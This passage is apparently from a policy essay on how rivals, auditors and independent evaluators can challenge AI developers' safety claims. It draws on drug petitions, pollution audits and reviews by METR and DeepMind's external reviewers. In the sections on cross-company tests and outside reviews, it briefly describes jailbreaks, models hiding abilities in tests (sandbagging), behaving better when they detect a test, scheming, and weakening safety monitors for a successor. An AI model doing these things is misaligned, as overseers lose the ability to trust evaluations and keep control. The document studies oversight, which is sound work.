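A competing developer can profit from a rival's mistake even if the rival has no publicly traded shares. If customers abandon the imaginary chat assistant because its safeguards fail, some of them will buy the competitor's product. The competitor also already has most of what an investigation requires. It has built a similar model, employs people who test for the same dangers, and has probably seen its own filters fail in similar ways. It could reassign its testers to the investigation for a week, whereas a short seller would have to hire them.

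But the same motive can make it profitable to file a challenge that has no merit. Suppose an established developer expects to lose $60 million in sales for each month that a rival's new model is on the market, and a challenge would cost $1 million to prepare. If a challenge could delay the release while officials consider it, the developer can expect to gain from filing whenever it sees more than a 1 in 60 chance of a one-month delay, whether or not the new model is dangerous.

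A rival may also file a challenge mainly to see a developer's test results and safeguard designs, which reveal a good deal about how the developer builds its models. That gives the developer a legitimate reason to withhold this evidence, but it can also use that reason as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

### Suits over false advertising

American law on false advertising comes close to allowing only interested parties to bring a challenge. Read literally, the Lanham Act lets anyone sue if they expect a company's false advertising to damage them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously read it more narrowly in *Lexmark Int'l, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2014).

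Lexmark, which makes printers and toner cartridges, gave a discount to customers who agreed to return their empty cartridges. It fitted those cartridges with a chip that disabled them once the toner ran out. Static Control sold a replacement chip to companies that refilled the cartridges, and accused Lexmark of falsely telling those companies that using the replacement was illegal. The two firms were not direct competitors, but the Court let Static Control sue because it alleged that Lexmark's statements had cost it sales and damaged its reputation.

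The Court required an injury to a commercial interest in sales or reputation. The injury must result directly from the deception, usually because deceived customers took their business elsewhere. A competitor driven out of business by false advertising can generally sue, but its landlord can't. A consumer tricked into buying a disappointing product can't sue under the Act, and neither can a business misled by its own supplier.

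Suppose the maker of the chat assistant advertises that the assistant can't help anyone grow a dangerous virus, and several universities choose it over a rival's product for that reason. The rival could sue over the lost contracts. A university whose staff had watched the safeguard fail might have better evidence, but it couldn't bring the same kind of claim and would have to rely on its contract or on state law.

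This rule selects plaintiffs who can afford experts and understand the product. A successful plaintiff may get an order against the false claim, or some of the defendant's profits, even if it can't quantify its own losses. But the rule leaves out many of the safety claims that matter most. Nobody loses a sale because of a false claim about a model that a company uses only internally. If every developer makes the same false claim, customers have no reason to switch, so no developer is injured. And if buyers care mostly about price and speed, a rival will struggle to show that a false statement about viruses cost it sales.

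The Act also covers only commercial advertising and promotion, which may not include a risk report sent to a regulator. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a drug maker's complaint about a rival's scientific article, holding that conclusions on a disputed scientific question were closer to opinion than to fact. A developer could argue that its published safety case deserves the same treatment.

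### Drug companies that petition against cheaper copies

The strongest evidence that competitors abuse safety challenges comes from the drug industry. Any interested person can file a "citizen petition" with the FDA without showing an injury. The petition can ask the FDA, for example, to require more tests before it approves a generic, which is a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug. Brand-name companies have a large incentive to file, because they lose 45 to 90 percent of their market share in the year after a generic arrives. A delay of even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017).

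*Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) examined all 124 petitions filed against pending generic applications between 2011 and 2015. Brand-name companies made up 92 percent of the petitioners. The FDA denied 92 percent of the petitions it decided. Companies filed 39 percent of petitions within six months of the end of a patent or other legal protection, and the FDA denied 98 percent of those. Bayer filed one the day before a patent on its contraceptive device Mirena expired. Teva filed eight to delay a generic version of its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone.

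The denial rate depends partly on how mixed answers are counted. The FDA gave mixed answers to 23 petitions, and Carrier and Minniti judged that 17 of these were denials in substance. In one, the agency refused every request for further tests of a competing product but agreed to disclose the testing methods it would accept. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* counts mixed answers separately. Of the 265 petitions resolved between 2008 and 2023, the agency denied 71 percent, granted 4 percent and gave mixed answers to 22 percent. Petitioners withdrew the rest.

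A high denial rate also doesn't prove bad faith. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* found that between 2001 and 2013 the agency denied 87.3 percent of petitions from individuals, nonprofits and other government bodies, which had no drug sales to protect. The timing is more suspicious, but it may also be innocent, since a company has little reason to scrutinize a generic until someone is about to sell it. The combination of late filing and frequent denial is harder to excuse, because if late petitions merely reflected when the problems came to light, they should succeed about as often as the others.

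Some commercial petitioners were right. In 2011 two drug companies, Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark, asked the FDA to limit certain impurities in the painkiller oxycodone because they might damage DNA. The agency agreed that makers of new versions should meet specific limits or show that the impurities were unlikely to cause cancer or mutations. It refused the companies' other requests, including one for extra stability tests that it thought would reveal little. An adjudicator can accept the sound part of a competitor's challenge without granting requests that would only slow a rival down.

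The cost of delay is also disputed. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites a study which found that petitions held up generic versions of the sleeping pill Ambien for 1,225 days, during which its maker, Sanofi, sold $3.1 billion of the drug. The FDA, counting more narrowly, found that six petitions delayed eight generics by 9 to 138 days between fiscal years 2008 and 2015. Carrier and Minniti suspect that this count misses some cases. In their sample, the agency approved six generics on the day it rejected a petition against them, and 17 more in the same month, as if it had been waiting to answer the petition first.

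In 2007, Congress tried to remove the reward for delay. It barred the FDA from holding up a generic drug because of a petition unless the agency found delay necessary to protect public health. Congress also gave the agency 180 days to answer, and cut this to 150 in 2012. The FDA could dismiss a petition if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face, but by 2016 the agency had never used this power.

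In 2019 the FDA announced that if a petition was filed mainly to cause delay, it would refer the petition to the FTC and name it in its reports to Congress. The FDA resolved 28 petitions in fiscal year 2017 but only three in 2023. In 2023 it received four new ones, found that none had delay as its main purpose, and reported no delayed approvals. The FDA thinks the 2019 policy may have contributed to the decline, though it can't be sure. Some in Congress want to go further with a House bill aimed at petitions that delay generics (Barker, 2026, *Sorensen drug-pricing bill draws criticism from former FDA official*).

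Because of the deadline, the FDA has to put petitions against generics ahead of other work, including petitions from people who have found a safety problem in a drug already on sale. If a law guaranteed AI developers a quick answer to their challenges against one another, a regulator with few technical staff might likewise neglect warnings from employees or customers.

The rule against automatic delay would also be harder to apply to AI, because the FDA can withdraw an unsafe generic but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. A regulator could require a quick finding that the danger is plausible before a challenge stops a release of weights, so that a company couldn't delay a rival for a month just by filing.

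### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results together that August. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards, such as filters, so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were generally easier than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to "jailbreak" with prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. On questions meant to expose invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often but invented more facts. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

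Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and its own for flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight, among other things. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than the Claude models, especially in cooperating with harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions detailed instructions for making drugs as an example.

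Each company therefore published results that made its competitor look better in some respects. A company that only wanted to embarrass its rival would have left those out. But each also knew the other was about to publish, which gave both a reason to be polite. The exercise is weak evidence of how either would behave in a challenge the other had not agreed to.

The companies' tests also had a bias that could arise without either company intending it. In one test, OpenAI's testers found prompts that worked against OpenAI's models, then replayed the same conversations to Claude. Claude did better than o3, but OpenAI acknowledged that this was to be expected because the prompts targeted its own models' weaknesses. For a fair comparison, someone would have had to spend as much time attacking Claude. A company knows most about how its own products have failed, so its existing tests may miss weaknesses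 specific to a rival's model.

OpenAI found that most of the problems Anthropic reported matched its own research priorities. It singled out some of Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, including tests of whistleblowing, as a useful addition. But neither company examined the other's safety case or tried to estimate how likely the other's models were to cause real harm. The results covered models already on sale, and OpenAI released a newer one, GPT-5, before the results came out. Because some safeguards were relaxed, the tests couldn't show how well each company's full set of protections worked.

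Access still depended on the rival's consent. According to Techzine, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterward. Anthropic told *Wired* that OpenAI's staff had violated its terms of use, which ban using Claude to develop competing products, and that it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The ban protects a real commercial interest, but it also lets the company being challenged decide whether its rival is testing its model or copying it.

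In September 2026, Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI, suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could voluntarily review each other's models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people think this is unlikely because the leading developers compete so fiercely.

American and Chinese laboratories would probably be less inclined to protect one another than a few companies in San Francisco would. They also have more reason to exaggerate, and each government might treat the other side's reviewers as spies. The exchange would also be uneven, because American developers can already download and test many Chinese models, while the strongest American models run only on servers their developers control. A limited exchange might work if both sides agreed on a set of tests and a third party ran them, so that neither side had to give the other its model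 or trust the other's account of the results.

### The Dawn Project's tests of Tesla's driving software

A business rival, or someone close to one, can also test a product without permission. Dan O'Dowd runs Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems to carmakers and other manufacturers. He founded and paid for the Dawn Project, a campaign against unsafe software. Green Hills doesn't sell a self-driving system, but it benefits when buyers worry about unreliable software in cars.

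In August 2022 the Dawn Project released a video in which a Tesla repeatedly hit a child-sized mannequin on a California test track. The group said the car was using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, objected that the video didn't show the software switched on. The Dawn Project then released more footage and a sworn statement from its driver. Tesla demanded that the group take the videos down, arguing that they misrepresented its technology. Some Tesla owners ran their own trials and reported that their cars stopped.

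Regulators' later actions support O'Dowd's claim that the software made dangerous mistakes on public roads, which was part of his wider complaint. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could exceed speed limits or cross intersections unsafely. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars after reports that the software had run red lights and driven into the wrong lane. These actions don't establish the video's specific claim that the software fails to stop for children.

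A neutral test could have come much closer to settling that claim. It would have needed a track, a mannequin, several cars and Tesla's records of whether the software was on and whether the driver was pressing the accelerator. O'Dowd paid for a demonstration that drew attention to the question, but because he and Tesla both had an interest in the answer, the public was left with two sets of videos and little basis for choosing between them.

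### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can also respond to critics by accusing them of secretly working for a competitor. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Musk, one of its founders, over its plans to change its nonprofit structure. As part of that case, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticized it, according to NBC News.

OpenAI sent one subpoena to Encode, which had campaigned for California's SB 53 and filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinnertime with a demand for documents, including his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others he had spoken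 to about the restructuring. Both men denied that Musk had funded their groups. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had sided with Musk in court, which he said raised a fair question about who was behind the group. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly about the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great."

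OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about the groups' funding. If Musk had been paying a group that presented itself as independent, the public would have wanted to know, just as investors want to know which hedge fund is behind an activist short seller. But a group can answer that question with a list of its donors. A demand for its conversations with reporters and former employees is far more burdensome to answer, and it may scare off the people most likely to know about a safety problem. Most of what these groups had said about OpenAI's structure and about SB 53 rested on public documents that readers could check.

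A challenge procedure could remove much of the excuse for such demands by requiring every challenger to name its major funders when it files. The adjudicator, not the challenged company, could then decide whether further questions were necessary. A developer should have to disclose its payments to friendly experts on the same terms.

### When rivals agree to leave each other alone

Rivals may also challenge one another too little, both because each is tempted to let someone else pay for a challenge and because they may share an interest in silence. Suppose two developers each know of a flaw in the other's safety case. Exposing it would bring either of them $20 million in new business, but the other's retaliation would cost the challenger $30 million. Both keep quiet without having to discuss it. A university or a short seller has no model for the developers to attack, so the threat of retaliation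 doesn't deter them.

A company can sometimes pay a competitor to give up its challenge. When a generic drug maker challenges a patent in court, the brand-name company may pay it to drop the case and stay out of the market for some years. Both can profit because the brand's monopoly profits are larger than what the two firms would earn by competing, and patients pay the difference. Carrier and Minniti note that stopping one challenger can keep other generics out too. The law gives the first challenger 180 days without competition from other generics, so the others may have to wait while it stays out of the market as agreed.

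The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments can violate antitrust law, but courts have to examine each deal. A bill before Congress would presume that certain settlements are anticompetitive. C4IP (2026), a coalition that lobbies for strong patent rights, opposes the bill, arguing that some settlements save legal costs and bring generics to market before the patent expires. Drug settlements can have these benefits because the two sides can split the patent's remaining years. A settlement that keeps a flaw in a safety case secret has no comparable benefit for the public.

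AI developers have many ways to reward a rival for not challenging their safety claims without obviously paying it. They buy computing power from one another, invest in one another and sit on the same industry bodies. Google, for example, makes the Gemini models and also owns part of Anthropic, so a successful challenge to Anthropic's safety claims would reduce the value of Google's investment even if it brought Gemini more customers.

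Rivals sometimes have good reason to cooperate. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development. If a model is too dangerous to build, an agreement not to build it could protect the public, and each company may be unwilling to stop alone. But the people negotiating a pause could also agree on how little testing is enough, or on which problems to keep out of their public reports.

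European carmakers did something similar with pollution. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do better. None of the three could embarrass the others by selling a cleaner car. Daimler paid no fine because it had told the Commission about the agreement. A regulator could make the same offer to AI developers. Companies that had agreed not to challenge each other's safety claims would then each have to worry that another would report the agreement first.

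## Auditors and evaluators without a stake

A reviewer who gains nothing from the outcome of a safety challenge has no reason to delay a rival's product or to keep quiet in return for a favor. But somebody has to choose the reviewer, pay for the work and provide access. If the company under review does all of this, the reviewer has a reason to please it. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

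### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. An auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

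Prices help explain why. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but taking and analyzing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800. An auditor who did the whole job there at the average price would have lost about $320, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements and made up the missing numbers. Factories could also shop around, so a reputation for leniency brought in business.

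Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these incentives for a random half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010 they assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of about $900 that covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges that never audited these factories re-checked a random 20 percent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

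In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The average stayed at $900.

Each change would have been less effective alone. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business, despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, auditors could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe. Randomly assigned auditors paid the old fee couldn't have afforded to take the samples.

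Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Of the auditors' readings at those factories, 29 percent falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the new arrangement, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of about 80 percent. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports posed the greatest risk to those plants because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off the electricity, for serious violations.

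In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, as the same firm reported more honestly at factories that had not hired it than at factories that had. The way the researchers chose, paid and checked the auditors therefore made them neutral, not their character. The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonuses helped on their own.

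Picking reviewers with no shares in the company and no friends there may not be enough to secure honest reviews of AI safety claims. Gujarat already rotated its auditors and threatened those who cheated with the loss of their livelihood, but neither rule had worked. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar pattern in credit ratings, from a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same companies was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

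Some of Gujarat's remedies would be hard to copy. Auditors can be paid a bonus for accuracy only if a second team can check their results. A second team can re-measure a chimney or rerun the virology exam that the imaginary developer gave its chat assistant, but it cannot re-measure a judgment that the assistant's yearly chance of enabling a mass killing is below one in ten million. Random assignment also needs a large pool of reviewers. Gujarat's regulator could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year, many times the number of organizations that can assess a frontier model in depth.

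The factories also knew when auditors would visit and could run their plants more cleanly on those days. An AI model may likewise behave better when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limitations of its assessment. The equivalent of an unannounced re-check would be a test that the model can't distinguish from real work.

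### What outside reviewers have found

No regulator randomly assigns reviewers to AI developers or re-checks the reviewers' work. Even so, several reviewers whom developers chose have reached critical conclusions.

In its August report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals the company did not intend. It made eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behavior was very unlikely, and that the company's protections would probably limit harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

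Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

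Both sides agreed that the risk was low, but safety that depends on a model's limits lasts only as long as those limits do. If Anthropic's next model were much better at acting covertly and the safeguards stayed the same, METR's agreement about the July models would be no reason to trust the new one. An adjudicator who recorded only whether a claim survived review would miss this dependence on the model's limits.

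The review also shows the value of confidential evidence. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A critic with only the published text could have challenged the reasoning but would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the access Anthropic later gave it, and described its review as relatively lightweight. Hands-on work has found different problems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result from OpenAI, where one of its employees worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety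 organization. These results support the Frontier Model Forum's view that people who test a system directly find weaknesses that readers of documents do not.

Anthropic has sometimes changed its claims in response to review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared drafts of its argument that its models posed a "very low" but not negligible risk of sabotage, and both organizations revised their documents during the exchange. But a company can revise a report without changing its safeguards, so a revision is only weak evidence that a review made anybody safer.

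The review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, involved far less cooperation. DeepMind had reasoned that a scheming model would need both exceptional stealth and "situational awareness", an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is operating in. It then argued from its tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

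The six reviewers first read the document separately and wrote down their concerns, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's opinion. Together, they worked out how the model might cause harm inside Google. Two of them then searched each step of the argument for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the conclusion if left unanswered. Each took one branch and criticized the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that parts of the safety case fail.

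One counter-case concerned the tests. DeepMind had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly. It had also inferred from the model's behavior on particular tasks that the model lacked a dangerous ability. The reviewers doubted that behavioral tests alone could ever justify such a high-stakes decision.

Another counter-case was that DeepMind was wrong to compare AI models to human employees under ordinary oversight. An AI system works faster than an employee and can produce more than people can check, and many copies may make the same mistake at once. People checking its work also get tired of alerts and learn to trust the machine. The last counter-case was that DeepMind had examined only its product, whereas regulators in aviation and nuclear power also want evidence about how a company develops and manages what it builds.

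The team's study of possible harms exposed a danger that tests of one model would miss. A model might weaken Google's safety systems, or employees might let them decay by relying too much on AI, and a more capable successor could then exploit the weakness. Situational awareness makes an AI product more useful, so DeepMind is probably trying to build it, even though its absence was part of what made its model safe. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify which observations would invalidate it.

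The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, even though they had nothing to gain from that result. The approach comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who recommends it to counter the natural tendency of people writing a safety case to look for confirmation. It suggests that a reviewer can argue as energetically as an advocate without having a stake in the outcome. But research on expert witnesses gives reason for some caution, because being assigned to a side can shift people's judgment toward it.

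Barrett and colleagues also judged the safety case by the standard for a real deployment decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was only a research exercise, some of their criticism is too harsh. DeepMind could have settled this with a short answer, but the reviewers had no right to one. They also spent much of their time reconstructing analyses that DeepMind may already have had. They wrote that with closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing parts.

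### Who controls the review

Whoever chooses the reviewer, sets the scope, grants access and decides what becomes public has a good deal of power over a review's conclusion, so a developer can influence a review without editing it. Suppose the maker of the chat assistant invites a scrupulous evaluator to examine the version on its website, but not the unfiltered version that its engineers use. The evaluator might publish everything it learns and still miss the main danger.

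In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They worried most about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods and might carry its secrets to a competitor.

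*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies held this position until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, usually removed only secret details, and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts.

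The companies have a real interest in secrecy, because an evaluator who learns how a developer trained its best model knows something competitors would pay a great deal for. But as one person told Reuters, the information a company considers its most valuable property is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. A new training method, for example, may be both a commercial secret and the reason a model has become harder to control.

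One proposal in the talks was to have company employees watch the embedded teams. That might prevent leaks, but it could also discourage engineers from telling an evaluator about a problem. Another proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organizations, each evaluator would depend more on one developer and could no longer compare several. By contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

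On October 15 Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR than it had reportedly wanted. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees received access comparable to that of Anthropic's own staff and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR's earlier review of the misalignment claim had started under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole document. Anthropic did not veto it or remove anything, and obtained only minor changes to the wording and method.

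Anthropic had the right to redact METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR stated its main conclusions freely but had to leave out most of its best evidence, because Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. A few redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

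METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers lose little by taking an evaluator's word for it when the evidence is clear, but other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, and they can't do so if they never see it. A right to publish conclusions is therefore least useful when the evidence is ambiguous.

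The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organizations, published an open letter in September 2026 on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work. One condition is that companies rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, backed the letter, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

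Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the idea of embedded evaluators borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Amodei had compared it with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Both comparisons leave out the fact that the government employs these inspectors and supervisors, and the companies they oversee can't remove them. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. The first point is correct for now. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge lets each company decide whom to invite.

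### Jobs, friendships and shared beliefs

Even an evaluator working under good terms may have reasons to go easy on a developer. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company operationally. By this standard, even METR's position is slightly awkward, because its embedded staff use desks and computers that Anthropic supplies.

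People also move between AI developers and evaluators. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight and previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley also worked at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Other people have held positions at more than one evaluator. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field, and someone who has worked at a developer knows where its problems are likely to be. But an evaluator's employees may be reviewing former colleagues, or a company they hope to join.

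Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some employees of AI developers. SE Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had dated or lived with someone at the client would normally have a conflict of interest, and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic by that standard. A less drastic remedy would be to keep only the people with close ties off the review.

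Many evaluators also share a set of convictions. Curi reports that critics have attacked some of them for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has spent heavily on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. These convictions could bias a review in either direction. Someone who expects advanced AI to be dangerous will look hard for evidence of danger, much like the skeptical adviser in Che and Kartik's model. But Anthropic's founders have expressed similar fears, and an evaluator who shares them may be too quick to trust the company's intentions. Evaluators who agree about which dangers matter may also neglect the same ones. If they worry mostly about models escaping human control, for example, they could pay too little attention to models giving bad medical advice.

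The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in it. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting work or pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

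To illustrate these gaps, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The story is a caricature, but all its parts could happen separately, and better rules could deal with most of them. For instance, evaluators could agree not to take a job at a company for a year or two after reviewing it.

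A rule about future access would be much harder to write. Suppose an evaluator charges nothing, but a developer's cooperation allows it to do research it values at $5 million a year. If an honest but harsh review would cut the chance of another invitation from 90 percent to 60 percent, the evaluator would lose an expected $1.5 million by publishing it. An evaluator that drew the same total value equally from four developers would risk only $375,000 by offending one of them, as long as the other three didn't also become less likely to invite it back. A regulator could remove the problem altogether by giving evaluators a right of access that did not depend on an invitation.

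METR does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, although developers have given it free access to models and computing credits. It can afford this because of donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The donors may have interests of their own, but no developer could close METR by withdrawing a fee. By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators.

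METR's record also counts in its favor. In May 2026 it criticized Anthropic's argument about automated research, and five months later Anthropic gave it closer access than ever, so at least one developer did not punish criticism. But if a company quietly stopped inviting an evaluator after a harsh review, the public might never find out, and published reviews would come disproportionately from evaluators that companies still liked.

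Another answer is for evaluators to publish their methods and as much of their evidence as they can, as Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, recommends in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. Other scientists could tell which evaluators were competent, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would in effect do the re-checking that the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

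This is a better safeguard than any list of forbidden relationships, because it would also expose an evaluator who was biased without knowing it. But it depends on the developer's permission. After Anthropic's redactions in November, readers could see that evidence was missing, but they couldn't check METR's interpretation of it.

Cotra also doubts that evaluators should concentrate on verifying safety claims. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and scientists have no settled way to measure the danger. Cotra would rather see evaluators form hypotheses about the risk and look for evidence, as other scientists do. This may well be the best use of METR's time, but it wouldn't replace a system of challenges. A developer could answer a general study of AI risk by saying its own models are different. And if the developer's claims are too vague to test,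 a rule could make it state them precisely, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires of people who object to reactors.

Governments could employ evaluators who don't need a developer's goodwill, but officials have interests too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026), staff at the US government's AI safety center were informally reporting to a White House office. The center belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. An administration that wants American companies to win a technological race, or that is quarreling with one of them, has a stake in what its evaluators conclude.

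### Four levels of assurance

Reviews described as "independent" can differ enormously in what the reviewers saw. One evaluator may have had a password and a week of access, while another may have had six employees inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the audit covers more of the company and the auditor relies less on the company's word.

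The scale runs from audits of a single system over a limited time to continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. An auditor at this level relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. An auditor of the chat assistant might rerun the virology exam and read the safety case, but would have to trust the company that the version being tested was the one on the website.

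They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. At that level, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole organization. The auditor of the chat assistant might read the company's unpublished test results, interview the engineers and ask who could use the unfiltered version. The access that METR received in October 2026 seems to provide much of what this level requires, although the right to redact limits how much the public benefits.

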